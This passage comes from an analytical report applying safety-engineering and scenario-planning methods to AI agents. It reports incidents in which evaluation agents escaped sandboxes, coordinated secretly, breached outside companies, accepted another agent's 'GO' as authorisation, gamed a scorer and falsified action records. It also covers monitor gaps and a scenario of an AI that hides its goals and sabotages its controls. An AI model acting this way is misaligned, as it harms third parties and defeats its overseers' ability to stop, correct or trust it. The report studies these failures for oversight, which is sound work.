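| Report safety incidents to the regulator under California law | None | The incident itself |

The documents are fairly detailed about the controls closest to the agent, such as access checks and code review, but much vaguer about the people who direct those controls. For example, they describe a mechanism that lets an agent run only commands on an approved list, but don't identify who writes the list. If staff add one reasonable exception a week, reviewers will see each change, but nobody will be responsible for judging the combined effect of the year's 52 exceptions.

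Carlucci and colleagues also found a named official with authority to expand deployment, by allowing a model into use before its audit, but no named official with authority to reduce it. Another row of their own analysis slightly weakens this finding, because it lists the safety officer as having power over scaling decisions, including power to restrict the scope of deployment. The gap is clearer in day-to-day operation, where the documents mention an ability to pause a model but not who may pause it.

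Carlucci and colleagues point out that an empty cell means only that the public sources don't mention anyone in the post. The company may well have someone in it. But their imaginary company combines the best-documented parts of several real ones, so an outsider who analysed a single company's documents would probably find more gaps.

### How ordinary work can weaken the controls

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, examines how everyday work varies and how the variations combine, while STPA and STECA examine how people have arranged the controls. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes what each one needs, produces and depends on. The output of one function may be an input, a resource or a control for another, so a small variation can spread. In FRAM, "resonance" is a harmful result that arises when several normal variations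 combine.

Carlucci and colleagues divided the internal use of AI agents into six functions. A developer assigns work, an agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team watches the agents. Two background functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. They identified four patterns.

The first is correlated drift. Over several months, staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review procedures unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure for speed drives them all, so the controls weaken together. If four independent checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, one dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each check instead misses 30 per cent, about one in 123 gets through, roughly 80 times as many, even though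 each check still catches most dangerous changes. Even more would get through if the checks shared a blind spot, as an AI reviewer and an AI author might.

In the second pattern, a model upgrade can suddenly create a similar gap, because the company tuned its monitor to the old model and the new one behaves differently.

In the third pattern, codebase saturation, an agent's code becomes part of the codebase that the agent reads before its next task. After many rounds of this, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's own judgements, including its mistakes. Staff use those same tests and documentation to decide whether the agent's new work looks normal.

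Finally, an agent submits its code with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may never ask whether the intention was sound. Carlucci and colleagues believe this affects careful reviewers too. A company could test the claim by withholding the explanation from half its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half finds.

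They discarded two other patterns. In one, an agent leaked data through the side effects of its normal work, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, a gradual decay of the control software, was an ordinary software maintenance problem. Reporting these discarded patterns is useful because it shows that the method can rule out suspicions, which it must do to help in choosing what to fix.

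FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should be done. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, since an AI agent's behavior can vary as much as a person's. More seriously, FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions and nobody is working against the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

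### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left their sandboxes, communicated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

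OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed timeline of its response. The last column below is an interpretation in STPA's terms and doesn't come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Feedback OpenAI received | What OpenAI did | Reading as a control problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the board | Feedback did not reach the controllers who needed it |
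| 27 June | A security alert; responders traced it to an evaluation and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Controllers had feedback but did not give the stop command |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage; responders found that agents had administrator access to a shared service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July | A safe action ended too soon |
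| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | The process model did not include OpenAI's agents as the attackers |
| 19 July | A security alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC | The stop command came too late |

The last row closely matches the UCA about a late stop command. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops, and during that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. A stop command also needs feedback confirming that it has reached every copy.

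The row for 5 July has an entry in the column that Carlucci and colleagues left empty. OpenAI stopped the evaluations, fixed the weakness it knew about and restarted them two days later. On 8 July, agents regained internet access. An analyst who had asked when ending a pause would be unsafe might have required OpenAI to first find out why the agents had been communicating and whether they could do so again.

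Better monitoring would have helped, but it would probably not have been enough by itself. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents by having another model read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, but it did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the breach. A figure such as 99.9 per cent of coding traffic can be accurate but misleading if the dangerous work isn't coding traffic. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved the monitors after studying the incident, so they may do better on this case than on the next one. On 27 June, staff who had received an alert and found the message board still decided not to stop the run.

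One of the 35 loss scenarios in the June study may explain that decision. In it, a controller observes the system accurately, but the threat she faces isn't among those she considers possible. Responders at a company that tests hacking skills would expect to see hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It doesn't say what the on-call staff were thinking, so this explanation is a guess.

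OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules correspond to the STECA row with no named controller for pausing a model. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor raises a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default for those alerts, whereas the June run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. The rule's effect still depends largely on which alerts count as severe. According to METR, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages, so a response within an hour could have come while the group was small.

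The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some were impossible because of an oversight by the evaluation's designers. Agents that persisted with such tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Many agents also had a false process model. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. It made no such check, and most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted.

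### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models reached the internet during tests involving an outside partner's environment and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dates from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Evaluators had given the models a fictional scenario and asked them to find secret information on another machine.

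*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left internet access open. This is closer to an interaction failure than the OpenAI case is, because the models were doing the kind of task they had been given, in an environment that was supposed to contain only practice targets. Anthropic and its partner could each assume that the other had closed the connection, just as each supplier in the braking example could leave the missing five metres to another. A constraint that no evaluation may have a route to real systems would have applied to the whole arrangement, and an STPA team would have had to make someone responsible for checking it.

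The stored transcripts contained the feedback, but about three months passed before anyone used it to find the breaches. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six of them. Staff reading these runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the six. People who review a few dozen cases a week have almost no chance of finding something so rare unless an automatic check directs them to it. A simple alarm for any connection to an outside address could have flagged these runs without reading the transcripts.

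The victims provided no feedback either. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also temporarily halted training and made organisational changes.

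### What the June analysis left out

Much of the match between these incidents and the study by Carlucci and colleagues is unsurprising, and so is weak evidence for the study, because its 35 general loss scenarios include late feedback, slow procedures and overtrust, which fit parts of almost any accident. The Rolls-Royce analysis identified a particular combination of conditions that later shut down real engines, whereas the June study analysed coding agents and made no prediction about cyber evaluations. The finding about missing authority to pause is more specific, and OpenAI's new rules suggest that the weakness is real.

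The incidents also reveal a gap in the model, because none of its six losses is harm to another company. What happened to Hugging Face would appear only as damage to the developer's reputation, revenue or legal standing. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited the list to the developer's losses, arguing that harm to society belongs in an analysis with society as the stakeholder. But a developer that used the list unchanged would have no direct reason to write a constraint protecting outsiders.

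Their control diagram also contains only one agent. The concept they wrote for STECA mentions that agents might discover unmonitored ways to communicate, but the STPA has no control loop between agents and therefore no UCA in which one agent commands another. OpenAI describes such a case from July, in which an agent hesitated because an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It accepted the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. A revised diagram would need an arrow between the agents and a rule about whose instructions each may accept.

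FRAM's assumption that nobody works against the controls also failed. METR found that agents had tried to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately use. The agents were still adapting to the oversight they expected. An analyst who assumed that everyone was doing their best would have had no reason to look for such behaviour.

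A CAST could start from the response timeline and examine why each decision seemed right to the people who made it. For 27 June, investigators would need to know what the on-call staff had seen, whether anyone had told them about the May observations, and what they stood to lose by stopping the run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from major developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI concentrated on the agents and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, so the published account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

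## How are planning scenarios built, and do they improve foresight?

Carlucci and colleagues based their analysis on the models and safeguards that AI companies had described by mid-2026. Such an analysis goes out of date when a much better model arrives, a law changes or a company cuts its staff. In scenario planning, people consider such changes beforehand by testing a plan against several plausible futures, called planning scenarios.

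### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His scenarios described different ways a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could begin. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he describes a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Writing a scenario forces an analyst to work out details that an abstract discussion would skip, and the scenario serves as an artificial case history where real cases are rare. Critics objected that such stories could be divorced from reality. Kahn replied that they were not predictions, and that the critics didn't know the future either. He valued plausibility but warned planners not to limit themselves to the most probable events, because real history often looks implausible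 beforehand.

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, took up Kahn's idea. They described the future itself, whatever route led there, whereas Kahn had described the route.

Wack's own account, *Scenarios* (1985), describes an early failure. In 1970, Shell's French company built four planning scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would relax its limits on Shell's share of the oil market. The scenarios suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is uncertain from what is already bound to happen. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict high water in the cities downstream over the next few days.

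Wack's team then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped oil as fast as the forecasts assumed, it could not usefully spend the income. Other countries needed the money but had too little oil. No country had both the reserves and the motive to meet the growing demand, so the team expected prices to rise steeply. In September 1972 it presented Shell's top managers with planning scenarios in which a supply crisis came in 1975. The oil embargo came earlier than that, in the autumn of 1973.

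Shell's 1972 scenarios are scenario planning's most famous success, but Wack reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. His team rewrote them in 1973 to address managers' main concerns, and he believes the new set worked much better. However, the oil embargo began that October and would have changed the managers' minds anyway. Companies also have less reason to publish scenarios that missed an important event.

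### From a decision to a set of futures

Planners begin with a decision that someone has to make. In an invented example, a software company employs ten people to review code written by its AI agents and is considering keeping only five for the next three years. The agents submit 1,000 changes a week. Automatic checks approve most of these and refer 5 per cent to a person, and each reviewer can handle 40 a week.

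The planners then list the driving forces, meaning the trends and events that could affect the outcome, such as new laws, better models and customers' demands. They also list what the present plan takes for granted, which Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call the "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and found 15 such assumptions, many about the supply of raw materials. The software company's ghost scenario is that people will still have about 50 changes a week to review.

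Next, the planners sort the forces. Some, such as a law that has already passed, are predetermined. Others would hardly affect the decision, so the planners can ignore them. The critical uncertainties are the forces that matter greatly and whose future values nobody knows. The software company chooses two: how much code its agents will submit and what share of it the automatic checks will refer to a person. Combining two values of each gives four futures, in which the planners can test both plans.

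| Changes a week | Share referred to a person | Reviews needed | Ten reviewers (400 a week) | Five reviewers (200 a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | Enough | Enough |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Enough | Just enough |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | Enough | Enough |
| 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 200 short | 400 short |

Five reviewers could cope with either change alone, but both changes together would overwhelm even ten. The company might therefore consider a new plan, such as limiting the agents' output to what people can review.

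For each row, the planners also write a narrative of how the company might get there. In the last one, a new model makes the agents so productive that managers give them three times as much work. The automatic checks, built for the old model, refer far more changes to reviewers, who get tired and start approving code without reading it. The table could not have shown that last step because the planners built it on the assumption that reviewers read the code they approve.

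Finally, the planners choose leading indicators, which are observable signs that an assumption that safety depends on is weakening. One is the weekly number of changes referred to a person. If hiring and training a reviewer takes three months, the company has to act well before that number reaches 200. It should set the threshold for acting in advance, when nobody has a reason to explain away a rise. Fazer's planners learned that managers easily set planning scenarios aside unless the company builds them into its regular strategy reviews.

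### When four futures are not enough

A two-by-two matrix like the software company's suits a small team with one decision and two dominant uncertainties, but it leaves out any other uncertainties. Suppose the company adds two more, the law on human review and the time it takes to hire a reviewer, and allows three possible values for each of the four. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

In morphological analysis, planners reduce this number by checking which values can occur together. The company might decide that its agents could not triple their output under a law requiring a person to approve every change. That pair appears with each of the 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of the other two uncertainties, so ruling it out leaves 72. Ruling out a second pair may remove fewer than nine more, because some of the combinations containing it may already have been removed with the first.

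With four uncertainties, this saves little work. There are six pairs of uncertainties with nine pairs of values each, so planners make 54 judgements to avoid looking at 81 combinations. The saving is much greater for larger problems. In an essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, Katzke describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 uncertainties about advanced AI. Their 47 possible values give 15,116,544 combinations but only about 1,000 pairs of values. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to find four planning scenarios that best represented clusters of their answers. Katzke points out that these scenarios have only as much predictive value as the experts' forecasts.

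The consistency check can also remove the most dangerous future. The software company's agents could still triple their output under a law that required human approval if reviewers approved code without reading it. A team that had ruled out combining a tripling of output and mandatory approval as impossible would never consider this case. It is safer to exclude only logical contradictions and keep combinations that merely seem unlikely.

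Cross-impact analysis, which two of Kahn's RAND colleagues devised, keeps unlikely combinations of outcomes but gives them less weight. Experts estimate the probability of each outcome and how much it would raise or lower the probability of the others. Millett used a version with as many as 24 factors. The method suits a team with time, software and experts willing to give numbers.

In backcasting, analysts choose a future to reach or avoid and ask what sequence of events could lead there, an approach described in the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. The software company might start from a loss in which harmful code reaches customers and nobody can withdraw it in time. The planners would then work backward, asking what must have happened just before each event. This works well when a team knows what it fears but has never seen it happen. Planners can't use it to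 estimate how likely the loss is, because every scenario is built to end in that loss.

Role-play is useful when the future depends on a few parties who react to one another, such as two AI developers and a regulator. Each player represents one party and receives only the information that party would have. Wack's team did something similar on paper when it considered what it would do about oil in Iran's place, and concluded that it would also raise prices and perhaps limit production. A single session follows only one path, so planners need to repeat the exercise with different players.

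### Which catastrophe to plan for

Katzke proposes scenario planning for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction, permanent disempowerment or permanent dystopia. The argument starts from the poor record of forecasts. AI experts disagree widely, and in one tournament expert and non-expert forecasters debated the risk for months without converging. The main uncertainties, which Katzke calls "strategic parameters", include when transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe.

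Planners need to consider these parameters together. Someone might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if safety turns out to be easy. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their parameters had 486 combinations, so they examined most parameters separately. A team that examined the software company's two uncertainties separately would have concluded that five reviewers were enough.

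To judge a strategy, planners also need a threat model, which Katzke defines as a description of an existential catastrophe and the immediate pathway to it. Choosing one is difficult, partly because nobody knows which threat models are both plausible and existential. A massive cyberattack, for example, could do terrible damage without ending humanity's prospects. Planners still can't ignore such lesser disasters, because they may raise or lower the chance of an existential one. AI-generated misinformation might leave society less able to respond to other threats, while an accident might serve as a warning. Even a well-chosen threat model can lead planners to a poor strategy, since the one that best reduces the risk from AI might give up AI's help against other dangers.

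One way to handle many parameters is to map how each affects the others and, through them, the chance of catastrophe, as Clarke and colleagues did with 26. Katzke considers the approach fragile, noting that safety engineers have moved from simple cause and effect towards systems theory. Leveson makes much the same objection to explaining accidents as chains of events.

Katzke suggests that planning for a good outcome may be easier than trying to avoid every bad one. But the risk has to keep falling in that outcome, because a constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would mean about a 63 per cent chance over a century.

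### Experiments on judgement and decisions

Scenario planning might make people less overconfident, change their decisions, improve those decisions or give them a more accurate view of the future. The few published experiments mostly test the first three.

Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and Yossi Sheffi wrote in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) that evidence of scenario planning's effect on executives' judgement was "almost nonexistent". They held workshops on transport infrastructure for companies and public agencies that intended to use the results. Two to six days before a workshop, each participant judged whether to invest in various parts of the network, without having seen any of the four planning scenarios.

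Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report three field experiments in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Contrary to earlier findings, using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. The experts did change their judgements, viewing an investment more favourably if it proved useful in a scenario they had worked with and less favourably if it did not. According to a summary by MIT Sloan Management Review, participants often changed their choices substantially and tended towards more flexible ones.

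The participants were experts making judgements in their own field, so the evidence is more relevant to real planning than most laboratory studies. But the evidence also implies that whoever chooses the planning scenarios can influence the decision. If an investment pays off in three of the four scenarios, most participants will probably come to like it, even if the fourth is the one that happens. Flexibility is also worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its cost.

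Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did. Another laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them abandon a strategy that no longer worked, mainly by strengthening their belief in a new one, though the effect depended on how well they had done before.

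A player who refuses to abandon a failing strategy resembles Shell's managers in 1972, so this result supports Wack's view of what scenarios are for. But a game has a correct answer built in, while a company can't know in advance whether it should change course. The book *Scenario Thinking* also questions how useful scenario planning is for strategic management.

None of these experiments shows that planners foresaw events more accurately. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some teams to scenario planning and others to an ordinary discussion of the same length. Each team would then give probabilities for a list of events over the next two years, and the researchers would score these forecasts once the outcomes were known. The researchers would also have to check whether the teams prepared for the events that mattered, since a team could forecast an event correctly and do nothing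 about it.

### Why a good story can mislead

The narrative about the software company has about five steps: a new model arrives, managers triple the agents' work, the checks refer more changes to reviewers, the reviewers approve them unread, and harmful code reaches customers. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the story will probably not happen even though each step is likely.

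A detailed story about how harmful code reaches customers within three years cannot be more likely than the bare claim that it will, because the story is only one way that could happen. A reader might still think the story more likely, because each step seems to explain the next. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

The 33 per cent applies only to that one route. If other routes added 20 percentage points, the chance of the loss would be 53 per cent. So planners shouldn't dismiss a loss because one story about it is improbable, or treat the story's details as a forecast.

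Writing out the steps can also show that a story is unlikely. Many of Shell's managers were relying on oil supplies to keep growing but had never seen the necessary steps listed, so Wack's team wrote a planning scenario in which supplies did grow. It required what the team called three miracles, the first of which was finding large enough reserves in all the main oil regions. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each region. With three regions and independent results, the chance of success in all of them would be 2.7 per cent. Success in one region might make success in the others more likely, for example through better drilling technology, but the chance of success in all of them still could not exceed 30 per cent.

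Many practitioners reply that scenarios shouldn't be judged by how probable they are. Ramirez and colleagues state the Oxford school's rule that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable", and argue that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. Millett adds that numerical probabilities suggest a precision nobody has, and that teams that agree on which futures are plausible rarely agree on how likely they are. Some planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally likely so that they prepare for each one.

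The reply holds when the purpose is to find weaknesses. The software company can learn that two changes together would overwhelm its reviewers without knowing how likely that is. But the reply fails when the company has to decide what to spend. Suppose a system for withdrawing faulty code within minutes costs £1 million and would prevent a £10 million loss in the fourth future but save nothing in the other three. The system is worth buying if the fourth future has more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. The planners therefore have to judge whether the probability is above 10 per cent, though they don't need an exact figure.

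Treating the scenarios as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem. With four scenarios, the dangerous one has a 25 per cent chance, so the company should buy the system. If the planners split the three harmless scenarios into eleven, the dangerous one's chance falls to about 8 per cent and the company should not buy the system, even though the danger hasn't changed.

Shell's planners also judged likelihood, though Wack opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios. They called the supply crisis the most likely outcome and the alternatives implausible. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Katzke likewise accepts that most strategies will work in only some futures, so planners will have to decide which futures are more likely.

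Millett argues that stating probabilities makes people explain their assumptions, and that without probabilities executives favour the futures they find most attractive. He spent much of his career using and developing software that calculates such probabilities, so he has an interest in showing they are useful. But his point about attractive futures fits the experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, in which people's judgements followed the planning scenarios they had used.

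### Futures written by language models

Planners have begun to use language models for research and for writing the narratives. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time to produce narratives and videos by half at Fazer and by 40 per cent at Unum, a British insurer. Their group includes a manager from each company. One of Fazer's prompts was "Make this alternative future description more captivating". A more captivating story may hold executives' attention, but it will tend to feel more likely even without new evidence. Fazer also asked the model for reasons why each future might be implausible and had outside experts review the descriptions.

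Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether language models could generate the futures. They used the futures wheel, an exercise in which participants ask what would happen after an event, then ask the same about each answer. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini did the exercise, each assigned a one-word attitude to AI such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In an early trial without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the results were risks rather than benefits.

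The copies worked through three rounds of consequences for each of four AI uses: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. The researchers ran the exercise 30 times for each use. After they removed benefits and duplicates, runs averaged 27 to 47 risks, depending on the use. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually, some with AI help. Without help, the experts produced 7 to 17 different risks per use and the laypeople produced 14 to 20. With help, the experts produced 23 to 32.

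Raters judged 93 per cent of the risks the model generated to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. The share was 50 per cent or less in five of the six groups of people working without AI. But the raters considered the risks those people generated more likely and more severe.

These comparisons are less reliable than their large samples make them look. One set of 170 experts rated the model's risks and another set of 120 rated the human ones, so differences between the raters may explain part of the result. Only seven senior specialists rated both, and they judged about 75 per cent of the model's risks to be systemic. The wording of the risks may also have influenced the raters, because the model was prompted for consequences with a wide reach and its answers are full of words such as "widespread" and "globally". One of the specialists doubted that griefbots could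 cause a collapse of social cohesion.

The experts gave the model's risks average likelihood scores of about 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, which seems high for the end of a three-step chain. If each step had a 70 per cent chance, the whole chain would have a 34 per cent chance. The cards the experts rated showed the AI use, the risk and its impact but left out the consequences in between, so the experts could not check the whole chain.

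After about 20 runs of the exercise, further runs added few new risks or benefits, and the model produced almost nothing about the environment. A stronger model might do better, since GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences in a trial, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because it cost about 1/75 as much per run. A longer list could still have the same gaps, because 30 runs of one model are much less independent than 30 people.

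The specialists found the model's lists broad and easier to start from than a blank page, and then added 19 risks of their own. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. The researchers' list of 27 representative risks for the toy includes social isolation, weaker democracies and distorted labour markets, but not the risk that a child tells the toy about abuse and nobody else finds out.

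## What failure pathways have AI scenario exercises described?

Several governments and research groups have written planning scenarios about AI. The detailed sets all contain failure pathways, but usually within a longer story about jobs, trade and rivalry between countries, so a safety analyst has to pick them out. The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that departments could test their policies against it. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five futures with two endings each.

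### Five British futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from six critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and grouped the scenarios into three capability trajectories. In 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most cognitive tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks if progress takes off.

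| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability does not mean weak AI. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it rarely has original ideas and sometimes needs help.

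The middle trajectory may involve slower progress than the word "continues" suggests. The office cites METR's estimate that in February 2026 the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 12 hours. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the figure would reach roughly 1,260 hours by the start of 2030, more than seven months of full-time work. In the two scenarios where progress continues, AI completes tasks that take a person "a month or longer". The office has reason to be cautious, because succeeding half the time at well-defined software tasks is much easier than doing messier work reliably. But a department that wants to prepare for the seven-month doubling to continue should probably look at Take-Off as well as the middle trajectory.

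The office gives no probabilities and left out any action by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The harms in the scenarios are therefore those that might occur if the government did nothing. The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, though it concedes that laws, costs or public distrust could prevent this.

### What changed after the first edition

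The Government Office for Science rushed to produce the original set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways. It ruled out the incoherent combinations, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13.

For the new edition, the office kept the same uncertainties but made job displacement a separate one. An annex explains the main changes to the scores. The old scenario "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows. In the scenario about mass job losses, the adoption score rose from 3 to 5, since many firms would have to use AI before it could replace so many workers. The annex isn't entirely reliable, because it gives Slow Burn a new access score of 2,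 while the scenario itself has a 3.

The safety score fell furthest in the scenario that became Take-Off, from 4 to 1. The older version scored well on safety even though its AI system was so general that testing it for every use might be impossible. The office says the new score better reflects the scenario's themes, which now include a system that hides its goals.

The revision also removed a dangerous combination of high capability and wide access. Both scored 5 in the 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", because developers had released highly capable open-source models. The office merged this scenario into Take-Off, where capability is still 5 but leading developers have stopped publishing their models' weights, the numbers needed to run or alter a model. Access now scores 5 only in Open Frontier, where capability is 1. Yet open-weight models currently catch up with closed ones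 in about three months, according to the same report. A department that tests a policy against only these five scenarios does not have to consider an extremely capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

The office deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first edition, and later added the Augmented Growth scenario for balance. In a small public consultation on the original scenarios, participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Planners may well have the same difficulty, so their scenarios could be gloomier than the future turns out to be.

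### Three routes to harm

In Take-Off, AI begins to automate AI research, and progress accelerates. The United States and China race, and leaders dismiss safety concerns. During training, the leading system acquired the goal of resisting human control, which it hides from its developers. They give it control over critical systems, where it secretly sabotages work that might limit it. Incidents look isolated, and repairs seem to work. Officials approve recommendations they barely understand, until the system has enough power to cause severe harm.

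The Government Office for Science doesn't explain what in the training produced this goal, who handed over which critical systems, or what evidence they relied on. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Race pressure explains why leaders would want to ignore such a warning, but not how they overcame everyone who could have stopped the system's use. An engineer would need those details to know where to intervene.

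In Open Frontier, AI causes harm without a leap in capability. A geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, progress slows, and cheap open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Investors pull back, and developers cut safety research. Criminals and hostile states remove the models' safeguards and run cyber campaigns lasting weeks, while some AI systems escape their operators and cause outages.

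The weakest part of Open Frontier is its claim that attackers generally outpace defenders. In Slow Burn, AI is just as capable, the gap between open and closed models has also narrowed, and developers have also cut safety research, but defence generally keeps pace with attack. Wider access helps attackers in Open Frontier, but defenders can download the same models, so the scenario needs a reason why defenders benefit less.

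Transformation Economy describes an interaction failure across a whole economy. AI generally does what its operators intend, and each firm that replaces staff with it is responding sensibly to competition. But when many firms replace staff at once, unemployment rises to recession levels, people spend less, and the lost demand almost cancels the expected growth.

This chain also has a gap, because the office doesn't explain why Britain attracts so much investment in Take-Off and so little in Transformation Economy, although US companies lead in both. Take-Off has even more displacement, but the economy grows rapidly because the rich spend more and investment in AI infrastructure booms, including in Britain. In Transformation Economy, profits flow overseas instead.

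### How departments are meant to use them

The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting from a preferred future and testing each policy against all five scenarios. A department can also consider shocks, such as a policy failing, a trend stopping or an unexpected event. In one of the office's examples, the safety checks agreed between government and AI companies fail because nobody can test a general system in every application.

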